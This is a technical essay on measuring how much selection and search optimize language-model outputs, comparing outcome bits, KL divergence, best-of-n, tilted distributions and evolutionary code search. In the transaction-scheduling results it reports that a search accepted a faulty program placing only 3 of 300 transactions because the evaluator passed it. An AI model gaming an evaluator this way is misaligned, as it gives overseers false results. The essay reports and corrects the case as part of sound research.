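Later work still treats KL divergence from the base model as the drawback of selection. Beirami and colleagues explain that a small divergence implies that the new model keeps most of the base model's capabilities. The aim is to get the highest average score for a given divergence. The ideal solution is a *tilted distribution*, obtained by multiplying each answer's base probability by e^(r/λ), where r is its score, and rescaling the results to sum to one. A smaller λ favors high scores more strongly. Sampling from this distribution directly is impractical because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible answer.

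*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) approximates the tilted distribution with a modest change to best-of-n. It draws n answers and selects one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is an answer's score. If two answers score 2 and 1, the method selects the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at λ = 1 and 88% at λ = 0.5. As λ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n, while a very large λ makes the choice nearly uniform. For a fixed λ, the divergence between the tilted distribution and the method's output shrinks in proportion to 1/n. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) reviews this method and others that approximate the same distribution, including one that applies a reward model to each token during generation.

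Ordinary best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, but the soft version also uses the distances between them. Best-of-n still produces an exact tilted distribution when the score is ln u, because the ratio nu^(n−1) equals n × e^((n−1) ln u), which is a tilt with λ = 1/(n − 1).

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) propose a variant called *Best-of-Poisson*, in which the number of draws is one plus a random number from a Poisson distribution. If the scores are uniformly distributed, the divergence is within 0.007 nats of the minimum for the same average score. The divergence is a property of the whole procedure, so it stays the same even though the number of candidates varies between runs.

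The divergence of soft best-of-n is hard to calculate exactly, so researchers have looked for bounds. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that depends only on n, λ and the range of the scores. The bound is the same whether high-scoring answers are common or rare under the base model, although the true divergence is usually much larger when they are rare.

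*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) gives an estimate that uses the candidates' actual scores. The estimate is log₂ n minus the entropy of the selection probabilities, which measures how undecided the choice still is. If four candidates have selection probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits, and the estimate is 2 − 1.75 = 0.25 bits. Averaged over many sets of candidates, the estimate is never below the true divergence of soft best-of-n, and it exceeds the divergence of the tilted distribution by less than one bit, however large n is. In tests on a model with eight possible outputs, it closely followed the exact divergence, both when rewards favored common outputs and when they favored rare ones.

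This estimate connects the two measures. If all 64 candidates have the same score, the scores don't affect the selection, and the estimate is zero even though counting candidates gives six bits. If one candidate is certain to win, as in ordinary best-of-n without ties, the entropy is zero and the estimate equals the six bits from counting, although the true divergence is at most 4.58 bits.

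## The case that a ranking leaves out too much

Some critics think that a measure of optimization should reflect the size of the improvement as well as how outcomes rank. Outcome bits don't reflect that size, because the definition in *Measuring Optimization Power* needs only a ranking. The number of candidates and the KL divergence don't measure how much better an answer has become either.

### Second best of three

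*Towards Measures of Optimisation* starts from an intuition about finishing second out of three. Suppose a user asks a medical question, and the base model gives three answers equally often. The second-best answer is almost perfect if the three are worth 0, 99 and 100, but almost useless if they are worth 0, 1 and 100. That answer has 0.58 outcome bits in both cases, because two of the three answers rank at least as high.

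The post tries to fix this by replacing the share of probability with a share of value. It multiplies each answer's baseline probability by how much the answer's value exceeds that of the worst possible answer, then adds up the results. The new score is the negative logarithm of the fraction of this total that comes from answers at least as good as the one obtained.

This formula doesn't capture the intuition. The worst answer contributes nothing to the total, so the second best of three always scores zero. A best answer worth 100 scores 0.99 bits if the others are worth 0 and 99, but only 0.01 bits if they are worth 0 and 1, even though it stands out far more in the second case.

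The post abandons the formula for another reason, which is that it depends on the worst answer even if that answer has probability zero. Adding a terrible but impossible answer pushes the score toward ordinary outcome bits, although the post claims it can make the score arbitrarily low. For example, adding an impossible answer worth minus one million raises the score of the second best of three answers from zero to 0.58 bits. The objection still holds, because an answer that never occurs shouldn't affect the score.

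### Armstrong's objections

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* cites an earlier discussion by Stuart Armstrong, who found a related problem in 2012. If eight equally likely outcomes are worth 0 to 7, the second best, worth 6, has two bits. An even gamble between the best outcome (three bits) and the one worth 4 (one bit) also averages two bits, though its average worth is only 5.5.

If the value of the best outcome rises to ten trillion, the gamble becomes vastly better than the second-best outcome, but both still have two bits because the ranking hasn't changed. If the value of the second-best outcome then rises to ten trillion minus one, that outcome becomes vastly better than the gamble, and both still have two bits.

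Armstrong also tried treating every gamble as an outcome, with all gambles equally likely beforehand. Certainty of the best outcome is then a single point among infinitely many, so it has probability zero and infinitely many bits. If we still averaged bits, a gamble with a one in 10^1000 chance of the best outcome, and otherwise the worst, would score higher than certainty of the second best. A commenter replied that averaging is unnecessary here. One can instead score a gamble by the share of gambles whose average value is at least as high. This avoids the absurd result, but it requires the outcomes' values as well as their ranking.

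Two of Armstrong's other points have nothing to do with values. Like the early readers of Yudkowsky's post, he noted that the measure doesn't account for how hard a goal is. He also repeated an example from another commenter, Tim Tyler, of a program that has to print the smallest number it can. Printing 0 scores about 33 bits if the printer allows ten digits and 66 if it allows twenty, although the task is no harder. The extra bits come from treating all printable numbers as equally likely, so the program would not get them under a base model that rarely prints long numbers.

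### A steady generator and an erratic one

*Optimisation Measures* (2023), a sequel to the 2023 post, gives the clearest counterexample. Suppose the base model gives three answers equally often, worth 0, 3 and 4. A steady generator always gives the middle answer, while an erratic one gives the worst answer half the time and the best the other half.

| Generator | Average value | Average outcome bits | Win rate against the base model |
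|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3 | 0.58 | 50% |
| Base model | 2.33 | 0.72 | 50% |
| Erratic | 2 | 0.79 | 50% |

Ranking the three by outcome bits reverses their order by average value. The erratic generator scores more bits than the base model, even though it makes the user worse off on average.

All three generators have the same win rate when ties count as half a win, so the ranking itself does not cause this order. The erratic one scores highest in bits because the logarithm gives so much weight to rare successes. The middle answer gets 0.58 bits and the best gets 1.58, which puts the middle answer only 37% of the way from worst to best on this scale, compared with 75% by the user's values.

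A textbook section, *9.1 Preferences and Utility*, considers someone choosing between a sure middle outcome and a gamble between the best and the worst. As the chance of the best outcome rises from zero to one, the person's preference must switch to the gamble at some point. This user would switch at 75%, while someone who wanted the highest average outcome bits would switch at 37%. Averaging bits therefore values each answer by its rarity, which may have little to do with what the user wants.

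### Six requirements and their consequence

*Optimisation Measures* goes on to ask whether any measure could do better. The measure may depend on the baseline distribution, the distribution after optimization, and a utility function. The post sets six formal requirements:

- **Continuity.** Small changes in the inputs never make the measure jump.
- **Invariance under positive scaling.** Multiplying every value by the same positive number changes nothing.
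- **Invariance under translation.** Adding the same number to every value changes nothing.
- **Zero for unchanged expected utility.** If the average value stays the same, the measure is zero.
- **Strict monotonicity.** A higher average value always means a higher score.
- **Convex-linearity.** If a procedure chooses at random between two generators, its score is the average of their scores, weighted by how often it uses each.

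The two invariances are required because the unit and zero point of a utility function are arbitrary. A seventh, informal requirement is that the measure be "interesting and not weird", which includes giving some insight beyond the utility function itself.

The post proves that a measure meets the six formal requirements only if it has the form

a × (average value after optimization − average value before),

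where a is a positive number that can depend on the baseline and the utility function, but not on the new distribution. This is just expected utility on some chosen scale.

The proof starts from convex-linearity, which implies that the measure is the average of a score attached to each outcome. By strict monotonicity, these scores must order all gambles exactly as the utility function does. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that two utility functions that order all gambles the same way can differ only in unit and zero point. The scores are therefore the original values, rescaled and shifted. The baseline must score zero, which fixes the shift.

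The theorem does not specify a unit. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested the standard deviation of the values under the baseline. By that measure, the steady generator gains 0.39 standard deviations and the erratic one loses 0.20. An impossible answer does not affect these figures. But they are not in bits, and they add little to the average reward that researchers already report. *Optimisation Measures* treats the theorem as fairly strong evidence that no measure can meet the six requirements and also be interesting, though a subtler choice of unit might still be useful.

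Outcome bits meet the two invariance requirements and convex-linearity. They fail strict monotonicity, as the two generators show. They also fail the zero requirement, because the unselected base model averages 0.72 bits here. They fail continuity at ties. If the middle answer's value rises gradually from 3 to 4, the best answer keeps its 1.58 bits until the two values are equal, then drops to 0.58.

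These failures matter only to someone who accepts the requirements. A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* asked why robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it should take less optimization than getting a menial job, just because the job pays more. One reply was that we may want to credit only useful optimization. Strict monotonicity already assumes this preference, so we can't use the theorem to argue for it.

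### The least disturbance that would do as well

The same post presents Scott Garrabrant's proposal, which drops convex-linearity but keeps the other five requirements. It starts from a measure of how much a procedure disturbs the baseline, regardless of any goal. The amount of optimization is the smallest disturbance that would achieve an average value at least as high as the procedure's, so any disturbance beyond that does not count as optimization.

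The proposal measures disturbance by KL divergence, but in the reverse of the usual direction. It averages the log ratios over the baseline P instead of the new outputs, and looks for the distribution Q that minimizes

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(y) log₂ [P(y) / Q(y)],

among all distributions whose average value is at least as high as the one achieved.

Researchers who study bandit problems, in which a player learns by trial which of several options pays best, have already worked out this minimum. *A Finite-Time Analysis of Multi-armed Bandits Problems with Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2011) reduces it to a search over one number. If the values run from 0 to 1 and the target average is m, the least divergence is the largest value of

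average of log₂ [1 + t(m − value)] over the baseline,

for t between 0 and 1/(1 − m). A proof in *KL-UCB-switch* (2018) also gives the best distribution, which divides each baseline probability by a linear function of the outcome's value.

For the steady generator, the divisor is 2 minus a third of the answer's value. Dividing each answer's baseline probability of 1/3 by it gives new probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The average value under these probabilities is 3. The steady generator scores 0.138 bits, the divergence between the two distributions, because a slight shift toward the better answers would have served the user equally well.

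The measure is negative when the average value falls, and its size is the least divergence needed to bring the average back up to the baseline's. The erratic generator scores −0.02 bits, so the scores are now in the same order as the average values.

The drawback is that single answers no longer have scores. A generator that always gives the best answer scores infinity, because no other distribution has an average value of 4, and this one never gives some answers that the base model often gives. A procedure that uses this generator half the time and the steady one otherwise has an average value of 3.5 and scores only 0.59 bits. No scores for individual answers could average to these results. Someone who has only one paragraph about the Moon can't apply the measure without deciding what else the procedure might have produced.

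### The same idea in the usual direction

*On Best-Arm Identification with a Fixed Budget in Non-Parametric Multi-Armed Bandits* (Barrier, Garivier and Stoltz, 2022) compares the two directions. Garrabrant's direction appears when a player keeps testing until reaching a given level of confidence, and the usual direction appears when the number of tests is fixed.

In the usual direction, the least disturbance comes from the tilted distribution, with weights e^(value/λ). To see why, let T be the tilted distribution with average value m, and let Z be the baseline average of these weights. For any distribution Q,

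KL(Q, P) = KL(Q, T) + (average value under Q)/λ − ln Z nats.

The divergence from Q to T is never negative. So if Q has an average value of at least m, the right side is at least m/λ − ln Z, which is the divergence of T from the baseline.

For the steady generator's average of 3, λ is about 3.64, and the three answers get probabilities of 16%, 36% and 48%. The divergence is 0.123 bits, close to the 0.138 in Garrabrant's direction. The steady generator itself diverges by 1.58 bits, so more than 90% of its disturbance is wasted.

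The directions differ more for procedures that almost never fail. Suppose one in 64 programs passes a test suite, and a procedure delivers a passing program 99% of the time. The minimum divergence is 5.9 bits in the usual direction and 6.4 in Garrabrant's. At a success rate of 99.9%, the figures are 6.0 and 9.7. The usual direction levels off at the six outcome bits of a passing program, while Garrabrant's keeps rising as failures become rarer. Garrabrant's direction is the better choice for someone who cares about reliability, but it hardly distinguishes a hard task from an easy one that the procedure performs very consistently.

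The usual direction also connects the proposal to standard training methods. According to Beirami and colleagues, most methods at their core try to maximize the average reward minus a constant β times the KL divergence. The solution is the tilted distribution with λ = β. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that only the tilted distribution reaches the highest average reward within a given divergence. A procedure that stays within the same limit and falls short of this reward by a small ε differs from the tilted distribution by at most ε/λ nats.

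Best-of-n uses only the ranking, but it can come close to this optimum. Yang and colleagues show this for long answers under the strong simplifications that each token is independent of the others and the reward is a sum over tokens. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* extends the result to models with memory. The divergence between the best-of-n distribution and the optimal one, divided by the length of the answer, shrinks toward zero as the answer gets longer. Where these conditions hold, ignoring the distances between scores makes little difference. The conditions don't cover an answer whose value depends on a single fact, such as the correct dose of a drug.

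### Are gambles a separate subject?

The critics rely on averages, which a ranking can't supply. Economists faced the same limitation, and in the 1930s some argued for excluding amounts of utility from economics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to recover a numerical scale from preferences between gambles.

In 2024, a critic of rankings argued that optimization needs such a scale too, because the real world is uncertain. One agent might achieve the best or the third-best state with equal probability, while another achieves the second best 99% of the time and the fourth best otherwise. A ranking can't determine which agent optimizes better. Averaging outcome bits gives an answer, but it turns the problem into maximizing a numerical reward, which the ranking was supposed to avoid.

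The answer also depends on the baseline. If there are eight equally likely states, the first agent scores 2.2 bits and the second 2.0. If there are four states, with baseline probabilities of 10%, 1%, 79% and 10% from best to worst, the first agent scores 1.7 bits and the second 3.2.

Altair had already responded to this kind of argument in 2023, in comments on the two posts. In his view, choosing between gambles is a task for agents, while optimization is only the movement of a state up an ordering and has "nothing to do with utility functions". Neither gradient descent nor natural selection has to compare gambles. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, moves in whichever direction lowers a number. In natural selection, random mutations occur and some of the mutants die.

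Altair adds that he has worked only in deterministic settings, where a system follows a single path and the question of how often something happens doesn't arise. His reply therefore holds for the score of a finished answer, but not for the average score of a procedure that samples at random. A ranking still supports some comparisons between procedures, such as win rates and medians, but these can't show whether the steady generator or the erratic one serves the user better.

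Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that choosing between language models is a choice between gambles, because the developer doesn't know which prompt will come next and the model's answer to it is random. They prove that no training method that learns only which of two answers is better can always find the developer's preferred model. Suppose one model is better on a medical prompt and another on a spelling prompt. Two developers may agree about which answer is better on each prompt and still prefer different models, because they disagree about how much each prompt matters. Their comparison data would be identical, so any such method would choose the same model for both, and one developer wouldn't get the model they prefer. Total outcome bits have the same limitation, since six bits count equally on either prompt.

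To recover the missing information, Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. They collected judgments on more than 25,000 pairs of answers, and each judgment took only about 6 to 10% longer than a plain comparison. In one experiment, people chose between two models that differed on just three prompts. A method that used the amounts picked the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for one that used only the comparisons.

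The gain was smaller in full training. Both methods favored the better answer in about 51% of new pairs. Weighting each pair by what people said they would pay raised the figures to 56.7% for the method that used those amounts and 52.8% for the method that didn't. The method without amounts did better on matters of style, by 66.7% to 55.6%. The payments were hypothetical, so the amounts are only a rough guide to real value.

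Disagreement between users makes the loss larger. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each user assigns answers personal values between 0 and 1 and compares them according to a Bradley-Terry model. The more reliably users choose the answer they value more, the less their choices reveal about how much more they value it. If users choose the better answer 99.3% of the time when the values differ by 1, and each user provides one comparison, then every method has a worst case in which it achieves at most 40% of the best possible average value.

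## How the measures differ on the same output

The answer about the Moon has six outcome bits however the user obtained it, but the other measures depend on the method used. If it was the only draw, the count bits and the procedure's KL divergence are both zero. If it was the best of 64, there are six count bits and the divergence is 4.58 bits. A model trained to give exactly this wording every time needs only one draw, so there are no count bits. If the answer has 200 tokens and the base model gives each a probability of 0.9, the trained model's divergence from the base model is about 30 bits.

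Comparing whole procedures requires averaging the outcome bits over many runs. The calculations below are original unless a source is given. Except where stated, they assume no ties and that no single answer has much of the probability.

### Best-of-n on average

Best-of-n keeps the answer with the smallest better-or-equal share among n answers. Before selection, each share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so an answer scores at least b nats with probability e^−b. This is an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 nat, and the average score of best-of-n is the expected value of the highest of n such scores.

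The best of n scores corresponds to the longest-lived of n bulbs. The first bulb fails after 1/n of an hour on average, the next after a further 1/(n − 1), and so on. The last bulb burns alone for one more hour on average. The mean score of best-of-n is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n nats,

and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits.

| n | Mean outcome bits | Outcome bits above an unselected draw | Count bits | KL bits |
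|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.01 | 1.56 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 64 | 6.84 | 5.40 | 6 | 4.58 |
| 1,000 | 10.80 | 9.36 | 9.97 | 8.52 |

For plain best-of-n, the gaps between the measures approach constants as n grows. Outcome bits exceed count bits by 0.83, and count bits exceed the KL divergence by 1.44. Each doubling of a large n then adds one bit to all three measures, so the choice of measure hardly affects a comparison between two large values of n.

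The gap of 0.83 bits comes from lucky runs. The winner's share is usually near 1/n but varies from run to run. A share ten times smaller than 1/n adds 3.3 bits to the score. A share ten times larger would subtract as much, but it almost never occurs, so the average is higher than the typical score. With n = 64, the median winner scores 6.54 bits, and 36.5% of winners score less than 6 bits.

An unselected draw averages 1.44 outcome bits. After subtracting that average, the outcome bits fall between the other two measures for every n above 1. For the best of 64 draws, the outcome measure is then 5.40 bits, compared with 4.58 bits for the divergence and 6 bits for the count.

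When outcomes tie, drawing more outputs can add count bits without raising the limit on outcome bits. If one in 64 programs passes a test suite and all passing programs tie, drawing 1,000 programs instead of 64 adds about four count bits, but the selected program still can't score more than six outcome bits.

### Stopping at the first good answer

Suppose the user instead fixes a share q in advance and keeps the first answer in the top q. The divergence is log₂(1/q). The kept answer is a random member of the top group, so its better-or-equal share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and q. This share equals q times the share of an ordinary unselected draw. Taking logarithms, the mean outcome bits are

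log₂(1/q) + 1.44.

When only the top 1/64 of answers are kept, the divergence is six bits and the mean score is 7.44 bits. The mean score is higher because an answer exactly at the threshold scores six bits, and most kept answers are above the threshold.

Count bits are awkward here because the number of draws varies. A run that succeeds on the first draw has zero count bits, and the average over runs is only about 5.2. The KL divergence can exceed this average because the rule that it never exceeds the count bits assumes a fixed n. With a stopping rule, the limit is the logarithm of the average number of draws, here log₂ 64 = 6 bits, because an answer's chance of turning up at all is at most its probability on a single draw times the average number of draws.

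| Procedure | Average draws | Mean outcome bits | KL bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 | 64 | 6.84 | 4.58 |
| First in the top 1/64 | 64 | 7.44 | 6.00 |
| Best of 173 | 173 | 8.27 | 6.00 |

The stopping rule gains 0.6 more outcome bits than best-of-n for the same average number of draws, but 0.83 fewer for the same divergence. Beirami and colleagues found the same trade-off using win rates.

### How far outcome bits can exceed the divergence

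In all three rows, the mean outcome bits exceed the divergence. There is a limit to how far they can do so, and it holds for every procedure and every ranking. It follows from the Donsker–Varadhan representation, a standard identity that *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses to show that the tilted distribution is optimal within a KL limit. The identity implies that, for any function f of the outcome,

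KL(Q, P) ≥ (average of f under Q) − ln(average of e^f under P) nats.

Let f be t times the outcome's score in nats, where t is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. If the outcome's better-or-equal share is s, its score is −ln s, so e^f is s^−t. Under the base model, s is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average of s^−t is 1/(1 − t). If the procedure's mean score is m nats, then

KL ≥ tm + ln(1 − t).

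The right side is largest when t = 1 − 1/m, which is in the allowed range whenever m is at least 1. Substituting this value gives the limit:

KL ≥ m − 1 − ln m nats.

The result still holds when outcomes tie, because ties can only increase the better-or-equal shares. Larger shares lower the average of e^f under the base model, which makes the inequality easier to satisfy.

A procedure that averages ten outcome bits must therefore have a divergence of at least 5.8 bits, and one that averages 100 must have at least 92.4. The largest possible gap between the two grows only logarithmically, so a very high average requires a divergence almost as large. The limit also applies to averages over many prompts, because the curve m − 1 − ln m is convex.

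A measured divergence limits how many outcome nats a model can average under any ranking, whether it comes from a reward model or a panel of experts. The limit can therefore be calculated before anyone has chosen a ranking. OpenAI typically reached a divergence of about 10 nats with reinforcement learning, which limits the average to 13.6 outcome nats, or 19.6 bits.

Practical procedures stay well below the limit. With a divergence of six bits, the highest possible average is 10.3 outcome bits, while picking the best of 173 answers averages 8.27. Reaching 10.3 would require a distribution with a very long tail, in which one answer in ten ranks among the best one in 13 million. The limit applies only to averages, so a single answer can exceed it. Answers drawn without selection have a divergence of zero, but about one in a million scores at least 20 bits.

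### A large divergence with an ordinary result

The KL divergence can exceed the outcome score by any amount. Suppose a developer trains a model to always give the same answer to a prompt, and that answer is of median quality among the base model's answers. The base model produces that exact wording with a probability of 2^−40, which is about the probability of a 263-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9. Training raises the probability to 1, so the KL divergence is 40 bits. Half of the base model's answers are at least as good, so the outcome score is one bit.

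If the wording had a probability of 2^−400, the divergence would be 400 bits and the outcome score would still be one bit. If the developer had picked the worst answer instead of the median answer, the outcome score would be zero.

The user needs only one draw from the trained model to get this wording, but would need about 1.1 trillion draws on average from the base model. Training selected very strongly for a particular wording without making the answer better. If answers were ranked by their closeness to that wording, the model would score 40 outcome bits. Under the original ranking, the base model already does as well, so the least divergence needed to achieve the same average result is zero.

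A developer who wants to know how much of the base model's behavior has survived needs the divergence, 40 bits, because the trained model has lost all its variety and the outcome score doesn't measure that loss. The divergence doesn't matter to a user who wants a better explanation of the Moon's phases, so the outcome score of one bit is the right figure for them.

### Choosing step by step

A search that scores unfinished answers can make the measures differ more. Suppose an answer is a series of steps, such as the lines of a proof, and its score is the sum of its step scores. Under the base model, the step scores are independent and follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At each step, the program draws two candidates, keeps the better one and continues from there.

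Each step selects the better of two draws, which gives a divergence of ln 2 − 1/2 nats, or 0.279 bits. The better draw averages 1/√π, or 0.564, so the search's total after T steps averages 0.564T. The totals of unselected answers have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √T, so the search's average total is 0.564√T standard deviations above that mean.

| Steps | Standard deviations above the mean | Outcome bits at the search's average score | KL bits |
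|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 1.80 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.78 | 4.75 | 2.79 |
| 100 | 5.64 | 26.8 | 27.9 |
| 1,000 | 17.8 | 235 | 279 |

One unselected answer in 27 does as well as the average result of a ten-step search, compared with one in 119 million for a 100-step search. About two thirds of the 100-step runs score between 20 and 34 bits. Averaging the bits from each run, instead of calculating them from the average result, adds half a bit or less.

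The outcome bits start above the divergence and end below it. In a long search, each further step adds about 0.23 outcome bits but 0.28 bits of divergence. The divergence grows faster because the better of two draws varies less than a single draw, with a variance of 0.68 instead of 1. This narrowing moves the distribution further from the base model without raising its average.

The search generates two candidates for every step, so it produces only as many tokens as two complete answers. Using those tokens to generate two complete answers and keeping the better one would average 2.16 outcome bits, however long the answers were. Matching the 100-step search by sampling complete answers would take about 119 million draws, because many good steps would have to occur by chance in the same answer, whereas the search can discard a bad step and keep the good ones before it.

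We can count the candidates in the 100-step search in at least three ways. Counting finished answers gives zero count bits, because the search finishes only one. Counting scored fragments gives 7.6, because it scores 200. Adding up the count bits from each of its 100 choices between two candidates gives 100. Only the last figure is a valid upper limit on the divergence, because each choice can at most double the probability of a step.

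Beirami and colleagues analyze the general procedure, which they call *blockwise best-of-n*. It draws n continuations of a fixed number of tokens, keeps the highest-scoring one and repeats. They observe that this effectively scores an exponentially large number of complete answers, much as beam search does. According to them, it generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and divergence with about a tenth of the n that best-of-n needs when it samples complete answers.

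The example generously assumes that the program knows the exact value of each step as soon as it is complete, and that no step affects the value of a later one. Real step scores are estimates. If their correlation with the true contributions is 0.5, the 100-step search lands 2.82 standard deviations above the mean and scores 8.7 outcome bits instead of 26.8. If the correlation is zero, the final answers are no better than unselected ones. The divergence is 27.9 bits in every case, because the program still makes a definite choice at each step, whether or not the choice is good.

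### Whether bits add up over tokens

Participants in a 2026 online discussion asked whether optimization accumulates as a model writes. If each token can contribute about ten bits, a long chain of reasoning might contain thousands, but it isn't obvious that these bits can be added together, and the answer depends on which measure they come from.

KL divergence does add up. Because token probabilities multiply, the log ratio for the whole answer is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens:

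log₂ [Q(y) / P(y)] = Σ log₂ [Q(next token | text so far) / P(next token | text so far)].

Averaging both sides over the new model's answers gives the *chain rule*, by which the divergence for the answer is the sum of the average divergences at each token. Beirami and colleagues use it to prove that the divergence of blockwise best-of-n is at most the average number of blocks times (ln n − (n − 1)/n) nats. For a 200-token answer written in blocks of 20 tokens, with four candidates per block, the divergence is at most 9.2 bits.

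With blocks of a single token, the same limit would be 184 bits, but the true figure is usually far lower because a few tokens have most of the probability. Suppose only two tokens are possible at some point, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Taking the better token from four draws has a divergence of 0.31 bits if the rarer token is better and 0.15 bits if the more common one is. The formula gives 0.92 bits. A token's log ratio can reach ten bits only if the base model gave the token a probability of at most 1/1,024. A text made entirely of such tokens would look very strange to anyone used to the base model's output.

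The outcome bits of an answer's steps generally don't sum to the outcome bits of the whole answer, because good steps can make up for bad ones. Suppose an answer has two steps with normally distributed scores, and each ranks in the top 1/64 of possible steps. Each step has six bits, but the whole answer has 9.75 rather than 12, because many other answers reach the same total score with one excellent step and one decent one. Two median steps have one bit each, and the answer they form also has one bit.

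In other cases, an output has as many bits as its parts combined, or more. If an answer is correct only when two independent steps are both correct, and one in 64 attempts at each step succeeds, each correct step has 6 bits and a correct answer has 12. The total can be higher than the sum when the parts depend on each other. For example, the two lines of a rhyming couplet may each be of median quality, which gives them 1 bit each, but the couplet has 10 bits if only one pair in 1,024 rhymes and scans as well.

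Steps that contribute equally to the total score can raise its rank by different amounts. Suppose the 100-step search selects only the first 50 steps and leaves the rest to chance. The average result is 2.82 standard deviations above the mean and has 8.7 outcome bits, 7.7 more than a median answer. Selecting the other 50 steps as well adds 18.1 bits. Each half takes the same work and has a divergence of 13.9 bits, but the second half adds more outcome bits because, on a bell curve, each further standard deviation above the mean reduces the share of higher scores by a larger factor.

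Many weak choices can therefore add up to a very rare result if they follow the ranking of the finished answer closely enough. A per-token divergence measures only how much each token's probabilities have changed, which is not enough to establish this.

### Sampling and search at equal cost

Researchers have compared independent sampling with search on real problems, mostly using programs that a verifier can score. In *evolutionary search*, a language model writes programs, an evaluator scores them, and the model edits some of the better ones. Google DeepMind's paper on its evolutionary system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), compares the full system with a restricted version that always gives the model the same initial program to edit. On two mathematical problems, the full system did significantly better than the restricted version as the compute budget grew.

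Such comparisons depend on how researchers measure the budget. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) point out that most work in the field gives evolutionary search and independent sampling the same number of programs. An evolutionary prompt contains the program to edit and parts of the archive of earlier attempts, so each program takes more tokens to produce. In their runs, one evolved program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample took 4,100 to 6,000. The average ratio was 5.7, so comparing equal numbers of programs gives independent sampling about 2.5 fewer count bits than it would have with an equal number of tokens.

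Each of three evolutionary methods ran 40 times per task on five tasks, producing 200 programs per run. The baseline was 8,000 programs per task, sampled independently from the same model, gpt-5-mini, given only the task description. The tasks were the Heilbronn problem (placing points so that no three form a small triangle), packing circles into a square, planning cheap data broadcasts (Cloudcast), scheduling transactions, and scheduling requests to a language model (PRISM). The table shows evolution's advantage in best score over independent sampling, as a range across the three methods.

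| Task | Advantage with equal programs | Advantage with equal tokens | Gain from the last doubling of independent samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 31 to 33% | 23 to 28% | 1.37% |
| Cloudcast | 2 to 6% | −1 to 5% | 3.63% |
| Circle packing | 2 to 4% | 1 to 4% | 0.00% |
| Transactions | 3 to 4% | 2 to 4% | 0.44% |
| PRISM | 0% | 0% | 0.38% |

With equal tokens, evolution's advantage was at most 5% in 12 of the 15 combinations, and in one of those sampling was slightly ahead. The three larger advantages were all on the Heilbronn problem. Oved and colleagues suggest that editing a good program keeps improving it there, while on the other tasks a fresh sample is almost as good and takes much less compute. They regard evolution's advantages as lower bounds, because evolution was still improving at the largest budget they could compare, while sampling had nearly stopped.

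These percentages measure value, and the last column allows a rough conversion to bits. Each doubling of the number of independent samples adds one count bit and, without ties, about one outcome bit for the best sample. If each further doubling adds as much as the last one did, the 5% advantage on Cloudcast equals about 1.4 doublings, the 4% advantage on transaction scheduling about nine, and the advantage on the Heilbronn problem 15 to 18. On circle packing, the gain from the last doubling rounds to zero at two decimal places, so a 4% advantage there may represent more bits than a 5% advantage on Cloudcast. The conversion probably understates the differences, since the gain from each doubling usually shrinks.

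The value of search also depends on the base model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution's advantage with equal tokens was 17 to 26% on the Heilbronn problem and 1 to 7% on circle packing, similar to the earlier results. With gemini-2.5-flash, the advantage on Cloudcast was 53 to 59%, compared with almost none with gpt-5-mini. Oved and colleagues conclude that the size of the advantage doesn't depend only on the task.

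Before the winning programs were checked, the largest advantage over independent sampling was on transaction scheduling, where one method scored five times as high. Its best program placed only 3 of the 300 transactions, but the evaluator accepted it. Removing such programs cut the advantage to 2%. Under the evaluator's ranking, the faulty schedule would have had more outcome bits than any valid one.

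Two searches can also use the same number of programs and get different results. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) split a fixed number of programs into different numbers of separate runs. With about 800 programs on PRISM, or 9.6 count bits, one method did best with four runs of 196 programs and another with 36 runs of 22. On Cloudcast, the method that came last with a single run came first with 40 runs.

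Other groups have found the same dependence on the task. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, gave each method $20 for each of nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate evolutionary system, on four of them. A simple sequential method, which shows the model randomly chosen earlier programs that ran successfully, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. On a version of the Heilbronn problem, the sequential method scored 0.0365 and independent sampling 0.0334, a gap of 9%. On a problem about sums and differences of sets, independent sampling had the best score of the three.

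*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tests a method close to the stepwise search above. In each round, the model writes 64 or 512 edits of the best program so far, and the best edit replaces that program if it scores at least as high. With the same number of model outputs, this method beat repeated editing of the original program on circle packing, but the two did not differ significantly on sums and differences of sets. The same number of outputs can use different numbers of tokens, so this comparison is looser than one that counts tokens.

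Beck and colleagues also tried training the model during the search, using a method that tests random changes to its weights and moves toward those that score well. On circle packing, this raised the average score of the programs but lowered the score of the best one, which is the program a user would keep.

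## Which outputs count as possible, and how likely each is

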